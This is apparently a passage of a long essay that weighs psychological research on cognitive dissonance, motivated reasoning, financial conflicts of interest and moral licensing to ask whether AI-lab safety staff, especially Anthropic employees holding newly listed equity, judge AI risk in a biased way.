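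The experimenters left out 11 students, seven of them from the $1 group, which left only 20 in each group. Two of those seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring, and a third had asked for her phone number so that he could explain. People who resist telling a lie are probably the least likely to end up believing it, so leaving them out may have exaggerated the effect.

Festinger reports a similar result from Arthur Cohen of New York University, who paid people between 50 cents and $10 to write essays against their own opinions. The less they earned, the more their opinions moved toward what they had written.

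### The 2024 replication

Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They invited some people to write an essay against their own views and told others to write it. In theory only the first group should change their minds, because the others can blame the experimenter.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this design, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis covered 3,822 of them. The 1983 experiment they based the study on had ten people in each group.

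In nearly all the laboratories, the essay had to argue for higher tuition fees, which the students strongly opposed. Researchers told one group that they were free to refuse, and simply instructed another to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, instead suggested other university policies for discussion.

| | Chose to argue against own view | Told to argue against own view | Chose to write a neutral essay |
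|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the unpopular policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support since an earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Choice had no detectable effect on students' opinions. But students who argued for higher fees ended up slightly less hostile to them than students who wrote about something else, and they felt more conflicted as they wrote. That fits the idea that inconsistency is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that students changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. Among those who chose to argue against their own view, the students who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because they hadn't designed the study to examine feelings. Strong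 opponents of higher fees may have found the essay unpleasant and unconvincing.

Critics replied that students in the second group had felt fairly free despite the instruction, and so may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that such groups had felt even freer in nine earlier studies, and psychologists had still taken the results as support for the theory. They accept that they have not disproved the theory, only failed to reproduce the main result of one popular way of testing it.

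In 104 earlier studies that compared forced and chosen essays, the average group had about 17 people. Researchers need about 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of these studies had that many. The evidence as a whole is therefore weaker than its fame suggests.

### Self-perception and self-persuasion

Other theories could explain the effect that did hold up. In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem suggested that people often infer their own opinions from their behavior, much as they would infer a stranger's. By this theory, called self-perception, a researcher who notices that she has stayed for three years may conclude, without feeling any discomfort, that she must trust the company. The students did feel discomfort, which Vaidis and colleagues take as evidence against self-perception as an explanation of their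 result.

The researchers who ran the replication couldn't rule out self-persuasion, in which people who think up arguments for a view find some of them convincing. Self-persuasion may matter more at a lab than anything else in the replication. Someone who drafts her company's safety report, or explains its strategy to recruits, is also producing arguments for one side, whether she volunteered or her manager assigned the task. The students who argued for one side wrote for five minutes at most, and their opinions moved about half a point further than those of students who wrote the neutral essay. Nobody knows whether that shift would last, or whether years of such work would add to it.

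### Doubts about *When Prophecy Fails*

Much of the theory's popular appeal comes from a story about a doomsday group. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with paid observers and pretended to believe. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that the group made little effort to recruit before the prophecy failed, but afterwards kept its beliefs and eagerly spread them.

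In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the three psychologists who wrote it knew they were. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. In August one of its leaders, the physician Charles Laughead, sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine printed it. According to Kelly, Martin recanted after the prophecy failed, and the group soon dissolved.

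Riecken also influenced the events he was supposed to observe. The group treated him as a spiritual authority, and Martin called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't come, he mocked her first attempt to explain why and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to have lost his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he himself had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken had prompted this reply, which sounds like a textbook case of dissonance. He then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin began to write the message that explained away the failure.

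Kelly relies on the psychologists' own notes, so his account is hard to dismiss. He also cites studies of other religious groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses, whose failed predictions made them recruit less. The laboratory experiments don't depend on the book, but the book doesn't support the claim that people who have given years to an AI lab would ignore clear evidence against it. A harder problem is that beliefs about AI risk seldom face a test as clear as whether a flood comes on a given date.

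### What high pay should do to beliefs

Festinger's theory predicts the most distortion in people who stay for modest pay, with barely enough reason to do so. Pay is a reason for doing the job, so it belongs in C. If the researcher's pay comes to weigh 11 instead of 3, her ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.33. She can then keep her estimate of the risk and her low opinion of the company's plan, and admit that she is there for the money.

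Incentive accounts predict the opposite. On these accounts people drift toward beliefs that bring rewards, so larger rewards should bend beliefs further.

Psychologists argued in the 1960s about whether large or small payments change people's beliefs more. Milton Rosenberg found that students who earned more for writing essays against their own views changed their minds more. Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones replied that his students had lacked a real choice, and reported that small payments changed minds more than large ones when people could refuse. Their two experiments had only 10 or 11 people per group, according to figures that Sleegers and colleagues collected, and choice made no difference in the 2024 replication. The replication didn't compare large and small payments, so the claim that high pay doesn't change beliefs still rests on small, old experiments.

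The claim may also not apply to people who fear extinction. Twenty dollars is a decent reason to tell a white lie, but hardly anyone thinks a salary justifies risking everyone's life. A safety researcher may be ashamed to count her pay as a reason at all, and a very large salary may make her more uncomfortable. In that case, Festinger's theory could fit almost any result. Sleegers and colleagues similarly worry that the theory allows so many ways of reducing dissonance that its defenders can usually explain a failed prediction afterwards.

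Comparing the opinions of well-paid and badly paid staff wouldn't show whether pay had changed those opinions. Festinger and Carlsmith describe an earlier experiment by Herbert Kelman in which more people agreed to argue against their own views as the reward rose, so the people who agreed at each reward level may have differed from the start. A high salary could likewise attract researchers with serious doubts who would have refused a lower one. They would then sound more candid than their badly paid colleagues, even though pay hadn't changed anyone's mind.

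Better evidence would come from changes in wealth that staff didn't choose. Anthropic's stock market listing provides such changes, because the value of employees' shares now moves from day to day. Researchers could survey staff anonymously before and after a large move in the share price, asking for their views on the risk, the company's rivals and their own influence, and compare the answers of staff with many shares to those of staff with few.

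If financial incentives shape beliefs, staff with large shareholdings should become more comfortable with the company as its share price rises, and less comfortable after they sell. If Festinger was right, a rising price should reduce their need for comforting beliefs, and selling should have little effect because it would not change the choice they had made. Staff would need to answer anonymously, since someone who praises her employer to protect the share price may not have changed her mind. Experiments on pay and judgment can test the incentive explanation under tighter control, but with much less money at stake.

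### Preferring what one has chosen

A person who chooses between two attractive options gives up everything good about one and accepts everything bad about the other. All of this conflicts with her choice, so cognitive dissonance theory predicts that she will come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

Festinger describes an experiment by Jon Jecker at Stanford in which high school girls rated 12 hit records. Each girl then chose between two she had rated as moderately attractive, knowing there was a slight chance she would get both. Some girls rated the records again before they knew what they would get, others after receiving both, and others after receiving only the one they had chosen. Only the last group rated the chosen record higher than before and the other one lower.

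Some results of this kind have a simpler explanation. A girl who gives two records the same score may still slightly prefer one, and her choice and second rating reveal a preference she had all along. But all the girls in Jecker's experiment made a choice, so any such preferences should have affected all three groups. Although it concerns pop records, his result is better evidence than a simple comparison of ratings before and after the choice.

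Festinger concluded that people start reducing dissonance only once they have decided and the outcome is clear. Someone who joins a lab could therefore start when she accepts the offer, which may be months before her first day at work. Joe Carlsmith wrote his essay after accepting his offer, but it is full of doubts about Anthropic, so if his decision had begun to affect his views, it hadn't changed them much.

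Researchers who resign also have a choice to justify. They give up colleagues, money, interesting problems and perhaps some influence, so they have a motive to decide that their work was useless, that they had no real influence and that the company was worse than they had thought. This motive should be strongest in people who found the decision hardest, because the option they rejected was almost as attractive as the one they chose. Two colleagues who were equally torn, one of whom stayed and one of whom left, could disagree sharply six months later without either having learned anything new.

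Coxon gave up equity when he left, which adds to the pressure on him to keep believing what he wrote. He has resisted the obvious temptation to disparage Anthropic, which he still called much more responsible than the other lab he knew.

### Bandura's moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people keep their moral standards and still act against them without much guilt. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways people do it. They appeal to a worthy purpose, use mild words for harmful acts, compare what they do with something worse, shift responsibility to an authority, spread it across a group, play down the consequences, deny the victims' humanity, or blame the victims.

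Several of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement resemble the arguments for staying. Diffusion of responsibility occurs when many people contribute to a harm and each feels only slightly responsible. The replaceability argument spreads responsibility even further, to applicants who don't yet work at the company. The careful-lab argument compares the company favourably with less careful rivals. The inside-influence argument appeals to a worthy purpose. Saying that the race leaves the company no choice treats the race as if it were an authority giving orders.

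People who leave can disengage in the same ways, for example by comparing themselves with the colleagues who stayed.

The resemblance doesn't make any of the arguments wrong. A surgeon also makes a favourable comparison when she says that an operation is dangerous but the disease is more so, and she may be right. She would be disengaging if the comparison stopped her from asking how dangerous the operation was, or whether she could make it safer. A lab employee can check herself for this by asking how much time she spends on her own company's failings compared with its rivals'.

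In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo published a study of prison staff in three southern American states. Members of execution teams were the most likely to justify executions, deny personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners. Support staff, who comforted the prisoners' and victims' families, rejected such thinking even more than guards who had no part in executions did. These support staff may be the closest parallel to safety researchers, because they did humane work inside a system that killed people. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether the jobs changed people's thinking or attracted people who already thought that way.

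### Staying while saying the risk is high

Deciding that AI isn't very dangerous would seem to be the easiest way for a safety researcher to reduce the conflict. Experts disagree about the danger, nobody could prove her wrong, and she could keep her job, pay and friends. Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, hasn't decided this, and neither has Marks. Their views count against the simple charge that lab staff believe whatever makes their work comfortable.

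Safety staff who give a high estimate of the danger may still be biased, because the estimate also has advantages for them. It conflicts with working for the company, but it makes their research and careers look more important. Many of their friends share the estimate, and some staff have defended it in public for years. Capabilities researchers get less comfort from believing in the danger, so when they keep that belief while staying in their jobs, it is stronger evidence that the belief isn't self-serving.

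Safety staff could test their judgment for bias by predicting whether a rival lab will delay a risky release, or whether their own managers will accept a recommendation, and then checking their mistakes. If they mostly underestimate rivals' caution and overestimate their own influence, that would be better evidence of bias than finding that they think worse of rivals and better of their own influence than equally worried outsiders do. That difference could also arise because staff know more.

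Some safety staff may not have reduced the conflict. A researcher may still believe that her company endangers everyone, still work there, and still feel bad about it.

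## How pay and status shift judgment

Even a researcher who feels no conflict between her beliefs and her job may want to conclude that her company is careful and her work matters, because she could then enjoy her salary, shares and colleagues' respect without unease. When a wish like this affects how someone weighs evidence, psychologists call it motivated reasoning.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

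The standard account is the psychologist Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people are more likely to reach a conclusion they want, but only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable to them.

Suppose a researcher hopes a new model is safe to release. When she thinks back over months of testing, the reassuring results may come to mind first. She accepts a good result after one test but wants to repeat the test after a bad one. Once she has enough evidence to support a release, she stops looking. She hasn't lied and could defend each step, so she feels she has been objective.

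Checking some results more than others can greatly raise the chance of error, even when every test is run honestly. If a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and the researcher repeats it only when the model fails, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36%. A second repeat after another failure raises it to about 49%.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this kind of checking in a 1992 experiment. Students tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a paper strip that, unknown to them, never changed colour. Some believed a change would mean they were healthy, and others believed it would mean they had the deficiency. Students in the first group, for whom the unchanged strip was bad news, waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test.

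Facts limit how far motives can shift people's judgment. Kunda and two colleagues told students that either extraverts or introverts do better in life, and the students came to see themselves as closer to the successful type. But introverts who were told that extraverts do better came to see themselves only as less introverted, not as extraverts. Similarly, a lab employee can't persuade herself that a model passed a test it plainly failed.

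### Whether clever people are more prone to it

If people need arguments for what they want to believe, those who argue well should find it easier to justify those beliefs. Complicated evidence should also make this easier, since it contains more material for either side. Safety staff at frontier labs are good at building arguments, and the evidence they work with is complicated.

The best-known evidence comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They showed about 1,100 American adults a small table of results that was easy to misread. Some people saw results for a skin cream, and those who were good with numbers usually interpreted them correctly. Others saw the same numbers presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that group, numerate people did much better when the correct answer suited their politics,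 and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan, a legal scholar, adds that motives can influence slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

Later work has weakened the claim about clever people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) looked for the pattern in a large representative American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook had also argued that such experiments can't easily separate the influence of what people want to be true from that of what they already know. Someone who has read a great deal about gun control has a legitimate reason to doubt a table that contradicts what she has read, whatever she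 would like to be true.

Nobody has established that intelligence makes people more biased, but it doesn't seem to protect them reliably from bias either. A brilliant safety researcher can think of more reasons to stay than most people could, and also more objections to those reasons. Psychologists can't yet predict whether she will come up with more reasons or more objections.

### Litigants, debaters and auditors

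Political beliefs are a poor test of how incentives affect judgment, because people choose their own politics. A better test is to give people a stake at random and see whether their opinions shift to favor it.

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments of this kind. They and their colleagues used a real case from Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same evidence and privately predicted what a judge had awarded, earning a small bonus if they were close. Then they tried to agree on a settlement, and lost money if they took too long.

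| When people learned their role, and what help they got | Plaintiffs' predictions above defendants' | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the evidence | about $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading it and predicting the award | about $6,900 | 6% |
| Before reading, in a later experiment | about $21,800 | 35% |
| Before reading, then listed the weaknesses of their own case | under $5,000 | 4% |

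Most of the gap disappeared among people who didn't yet know their role, since they had no reason to lean either way. The bias therefore seems to enter while people read and weigh the evidence. When asked how a neutral person would rate various arguments, people expected the ones for their own side to seem more convincing.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teacher wage negotiations in Pennsylvania. Union and school board leaders, who negotiated for a living, each listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Teachers in the unions' comparison districts earned about $700 a year more, on average, than those in the school boards' districts, so experience hadn't removed the bias.

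In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign each team a side at random and give it about fifteen minutes to prepare. The debaters soon judged factual claims in favour of their assigned side and grew more confident that it had the better case. An hour of hearing the other side didn't remove the effect. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but this is probably the most useful result for thinking about AI labs. The debaters were experienced arguers who knew that chance had given them their position, and they had little to gain except winning, whereas a lab employee usually chose her side and argues for it for years.

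The careful-lab argument requires a low opinion of other companies, and *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) suggests one way people might form it. In the experiment, two players each earned ten tokens by doing dull tasks. The first player could then take tokens from the second, while the second could cheat the first by cashing in everyone's tokens at a low price in return for a private payment. Some first players could take up to eight tokens and others at most two, but the second players didn't know about this difference and so had no reason to behave differently. The first players who could take up to eight tokens took more, and also thought more of the second players were cheats.

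This finding may not generalize. *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs* (Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber, 2020) used a similar game and found no difference between the beliefs of players who could profit from thinking badly of their opponents and those of neutral observers. Lab staff may well be right about their rivals, too. Coxon, who had worked at one of the labs, told Axios that he sometimes noticed what seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. This was his impression of the culture, and by then he had his own decision to defend.

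Auditors resemble safety staff more closely than students do, because the company they judge also pays them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, asked people to estimate the value of a fictional firm while acting as auditor for either its buyer or its seller. The sellers' auditors gave estimates about 30% higher, even though they answered in private and were offered a reward for matching the valuation of impartial experts. Bazerman and colleagues also gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous sets of accounts. Imagining that the firm itself had hired them made the auditors about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, even though they had no money at stake.

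### Warnings, rewards for accuracy and disclosure

In one of the mock lawsuits, explaining the bias to participants before they predicted the award didn't change the gap between the two sides. People expected their opponents to be biased, but not themselves. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) found a similar pattern in *Of Principles and Pens*, which surveyed medical residents about gifts and other contact from drug companies. While 61% said that such promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, only 16% thought the same of other doctors.

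Paying people to be accurate has also done little to reduce bias. The auditors and the litigants were biased despite such a reward, and the debaters stayed biased when the researchers made theirs ten times larger. Those sums were modest, and a safety researcher has a far stronger reason to be right, since she and her family could die if the labs get safety wrong. But one employee's opinion will hardly change that outcome, whereas believing that her work is worthwhile makes every working day more pleasant.

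Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average, while those paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the guessers also knew that advisers were paid for high guesses, the average suggestion rose to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Some of the advisers' exaggeration was surely deliberate, so the experiment is better evidence about advice than about sincere belief. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an employee who admits to owning shares has dealt with the conflict of interest.

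Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case was the only remedy that clearly worked. A lab could easily copy it by having each member of a safety team write down, before a vote on a release, the best evidence against the way she is inclined to vote. Researchers could also judge test results before they learn which company's model produced them, a precaution suggested by the order of events in the first mock lawsuit.

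### What Anthropic's staff have at stake

The sums in these experiments were tiny, whereas Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made its employees some of the richest staff of any company in history. The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) come from the company's final prospectus. They cover options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which become shares once an employee has worked for long enough.

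| | Number | Value at the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion, less about $5 billion to exercise them |
| Restricted stock units | 1.03 billion | $85 billion |
| Both, per employee | | about $44 million |

The average overstates what a typical employee has, because early staff hold far more than recent recruits and the figures are before tax. The prospectus doesn't show who holds what, so outsiders have modelled the distribution, and their estimates vary. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, cites CNBC's figure of at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate of 600, with up to 2,800 people holding more than $10 million and nearly everyone at the company a millionaire.

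The restricted stock units matter most to someone thinking of leaving, because staff who leave before meeting the length-of-service condition would normally lose them. None of the units in the table had yet met that condition, and they come to about $16 million per employee. Coxon left before any of his had vested.

Staff who stay can't sell all their stock at once. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company announces its results for 2026. Until then, most of their wealth rises and falls with the share price. On the first day the price rose 17%, to $97.17, which added about $40 billion to the value of the awards. A researcher with shares worth $10 million loses $1 million if the price falls by 10%, and a delay to an important model could plausibly cause such a fall.

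Much less is public about the other labs. Private companies sometimes arrange tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock this way, according to Reuters. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. Salaries are small compared with these share values but still high. One participant in an online discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic said the company's 2025 offers to mid-level engineers and researchers were around $550,000.

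Anthropic's leaders seem to have noticed the danger. According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money before mission, and the company asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. The question is sensible, but candidates can guess the answer the company wants.

These figures describe incentives, but nobody has published a study of whether Anthropic's shares changed what its staff believe about AI risk. The experiments make some effect plausible, but we can't infer its size from them because none compared a $40 stake with a $40 million one. The effect may not grow much with the sum, since debaters and auditors changed their views for almost nothing. People who already have tens of millions may also care less about the next million than a student cares about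 $10.

### Giving the money away

Many of Anthropic's staff intend to donate much of their wealth. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the seven founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' stock donations with more stock.

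Someone who pledges shares to charity doesn't want that money for herself, but she still has a reason to want a high share price. According to an employee who helps colleagues plan their donations, the company adds three shares for each one that fairly early staff give, on up to half their equity, and one for each that later staff give, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $20 million and pledges half. The match turns her $10 million into $40 million for charity. If the share price then falls by 10%, she loses $1 million from the half she kept, and her charities lose $4 million. If she cares a great deal about malaria or animal suffering, the charities' loss may upset her more than her own. Her wish to avoid that loss is also harder to recognise as a bias, because it feels like concern for others.

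Donations extend the incentive beyond the company. AsiaOne cites a rough estimate that wealth from leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Some of it will presumably go to organisations that study AI safety and criticise the labs. Their staff will then have a reason to hope Anthropic's shares do well, or at least to avoid offending the people who own them. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose organisation Coefficient Giving funds AI safety work, invested early in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally.

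### Whether safety staff should refuse equity

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, one critic asked why he felt comfortable taking shares. The critic thought that no one who assesses whether a model is safe should stand to lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. He argued that people measure AI risk so poorly that it will rarely be obvious when survival is at stake, and that even honourable people rationalize when the evidence is that ambiguous. Kunda's account supports him, since ambiguous evidence lets people build a case for what they want.

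Anthropic accepts this reasoning for some of its overseers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose a majority of the company's directors, and says the trustees should be "financially disinterested". The company hasn't applied that standard to the researchers whose findings the directors will depend on.

An employee who holds shares told the critic that the shares hardly affect his decisions, and that he doesn't think about them when he argues inside the company for something commercially costly. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the survey of medical residents supports this. The employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He also thought that many other things biased him far more than the shares did, including the people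 around him, a secure and prestigious job, not wanting to hurt anyone's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know.

He may be right. The debaters had only a team to support, and the professional auditors had only an imagined client. If a role and some loyalty are enough to shift a judgment, a safety researcher can sign a form to refuse equity and still have most of her reasons to think well of her employer, because she can't give up the other reasons on the list that way.

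Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider as he learned more about his role. He took the conflict seriously, but he also wanted to be able to donate, fund his own projects and help his family. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. If safety staff alone had to give up equity without compensation, strong researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to choose capabilities work instead. A lab could avoid that by paying its safety staff the same total in cash, which seems the best of the options he discusses. They would then not lose income by recommending a delay. They would still lose it by leaving, and Carlsmith noted that someone on a large salary also has a reason not to annoy her managers.

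One argument for keeping equity is that it can make an employee more persuasive inside the company. If she tells her colleagues that a release should wait, and that the delay will cost her as much as them, she is speaking against her own interest. They have more reason to believe her than someone with nothing to lose. The effect may be reversed with the public, because many people think talk of extinction is good for business. Coxon made a point of telling Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

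That argument is sound about warnings, but a company also learns from the absence of warnings. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A researcher without shares in the company objects 80% of the time if the flaw is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Owning shares makes her more reluctant to object, so she does so 40% of the time if the flaw is real and 5% of the time if it isn't.

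| | Chance of a flaw if she objects | Chance of a flaw if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Without shares | 80% | 20% |
| With shares | 89% | 39% |

When a safety researcher in this example holds shares, her objection is stronger evidence of a flaw, but she misses 60% of real flaws instead of 20%, so her silence is much less reassuring. These numbers are invented, and a researcher whose shares don't influence her would behave the same with or without them. But labs release most models after nobody has objected strongly enough to stop them, so a company that pays its safety staff in shares should worry more about objections they fail to raise.

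## Whether doing safety work makes people easier on the rest of what a lab does

Moral licensing may keep a safety researcher from objecting to what her lab does, even when she has no financial reason to stay quiet. Psychologists use the term for behaving less well after doing something good, because the good act seems to have earned the right to. Suppose a researcher spends the day finding a dangerous flaw in a model and helping to fix it. That evening she learns that the company has cut short the testing of another model, and she says nothing because she feels she has already done her part.

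If moral licensing is common at labs, safety work makes the people best placed to complain less likely to do so. But the evidence for moral licensing is much weaker than when psychologists first described it, and in some experiments good acts made people more likely to behave well afterward.

### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways in which a good act might license a bad one. The first is that good acts earn people moral credits. Each good act raises a person's opinion of herself, and once that opinion is high enough, she can do something she knows is wrong and still think well of herself. The bad act needn't be related to the good ones, so a morning of safety research could make someone more willing to pad an expense claim.

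The other explanation is that good acts serve as credentials, which change how a person sees what she does next. A researcher who has just shown how much she cares about safety may see her silence about the shortened test as sound judgment, when she would otherwise have called it cowardice. Credentials should have this effect only if both acts concern the same subject and the later one is open to interpretation. Credits have a limit too, according to theorists discussed in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). People avoid looking like hypocrites, so they should be unlikely to use credits to excuse a blatant breach of the principle they have just upheld.

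Benoît Monin and Dale Miller made the idea famous with three experiments in 2001. In one, some students had the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements about "most women", while others read milder versions about "some women". Everyone then considered a job in a stereotypically male industry. Students who had been able to reject the blatant statements were more willing to say the job suited a man better.

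In another experiment, students chose among applicants for an ordinary job. For some students the strongest applicant was black, so choosing him showed that they weren't prejudiced. These students were then more likely than the others to prefer a white recruit for a police force whose officers were hostile to black colleagues. That preference might come from racism or from concern for a black recruit, and credentials are thought to work only when a choice is ambiguous in this way.

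In the last experiment, the effect appeared even when the person who saw the later choice knew nothing about the earlier one. This suggested that people were reassuring themselves and not just managing their reputations. However, the comparison included only 21 people, according to Kuper and Bott (2019) in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*

### How well the effect has held up

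Researchers usually measure licensing by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. In *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an effect of 0.31. With an effect of that size, about 62% of people who had done something good would behave worse than the average person who hadn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. They also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. If journals prefer positive results, the published average will be too high.

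Kuper and Bott corrected for selective publication in two ways. The first method estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. It uses the fact that selective publication inflates the results of small studies the most, because they need large effects to look convincing. This method gave −0.05, which is effectively zero. The second method estimates how many disappointing results were never published, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the lower figure may be too low and the higher one too high.

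Attempts to repeat particular experiments have mostly found weak effects or none. In a well-known study, people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, by Blanken and three colleagues, tested this and a similar result with 105, 150 and 940 participants and found no licensing. A project involving many laboratories repeated the experiment with sexist statements on more than 3,000 people and found licensing, but the effect was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. *Licensing via Credentials*, by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), repeated the hiring experiment with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for race and reversed for gender.

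Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose studies at random from the literature and repeated them with two and a half times as many people. Random selection avoided the criticism that a failed replication picked an unusually weak study. In the originals, 73% of 25 findings showed licensing. In the repeats, 8% did, 20% showed the opposite and 72% showed nothing clear.

All those repeats took place online, which may matter because licensing may depend on being watched. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared observed people with unobserved people. After correction for publication bias, the effect was about 0.51 when someone was clearly watching and about zero when nobody was. Their explanation is that people with an established reputation can behave slightly worse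 without losing it. The result for observed people comes from only 11 effects and 546 participants, and the plausible range runs from 0 to 0.79. It is the best remaining evidence for licensing, but experiments that randomly assign who is watched would need to confirm it.

### When good acts make people more consistent

Salespeople and fundraisers have long relied on the opposite tendency. Someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one, perhaps because she now thinks of herself as helpful. Ferguson and colleagues combined experiments of this kind with licensing studies, which earlier reviewers had reviewed separately. Across 217 results the average effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, but it varied a good deal between types of study.

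| Type of study | Average effect (positive = licensing, negative = consistency) |
|---|---|
| People imagined doing good | 0.17 |
| People recalled doing good | about 0 |
| People actually did good | −0.16 |
| The later act concerned a different subject | 0.17 |
| The later act concerned the same subject | −0.06 |
| The later act was a bad one, such as cheating | 0.25 |
| A small request to do good came before a larger one | −0.44 |

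The third row seems the most relevant to safety researchers, who do real work rather than imagine it, but it doesn't settle the matter in their favour. It includes the experiments with small and large requests, which could account for much of the difference, and these averages aren't corrected for unpublished results. The figures also don't fit the credentials account, which predicts licensing when both acts concern the same subject.

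Psychologists have proposed conditions that determine whether a good act leads to licensing or consistency. According to Mullen and Monin's review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), people tend to be consistent when they think abstractly about how an act reflects their values, and to license themselves to behave worse when they think concretely about what they have done. Other studies have linked consistency to acts that require sacrifice, and to seeing an act as commitment to a goal rather than progress towards it.

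On this account, a researcher would become stricter about her employer if she took a pay cut to work on safety and thinks of it as her life's purpose, but more lenient if she thinks of the four bugs she fixed this week. However, Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments that focused people on their identity with those that focused them on their behaviour, and found no reliable difference. Donnelly and colleagues say nobody understands well when each effect occurs.

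### When the employer does the good deed

Lab staff may also take credit for what their company does. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested a version of this by hiring people online to transcribe images, without telling them they were in an experiment. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* explains that the employer paid part of the wage in advance, so workers could take the money and do nothing, or falsely report that an image was unreadable. Some workers learned that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education work.

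The published version, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, covers more than 1,500 workers and finds that the number who shirked rose by 24% when the employer gave to charity. Chicago Booth reports a 20% rise from an earlier version with more than 3,000 workers. Cheating was most common when the employer said it gave on the workers' behalf, as licensing predicts, since those workers had the most reason to feel that the good deed was theirs. List and Momeni also tested moving part of the wage to charity. Cheating rose by 25% when they moved 5% of the wage and by 53% when they moved 29%, but those workers may simply have resented the pay cut.

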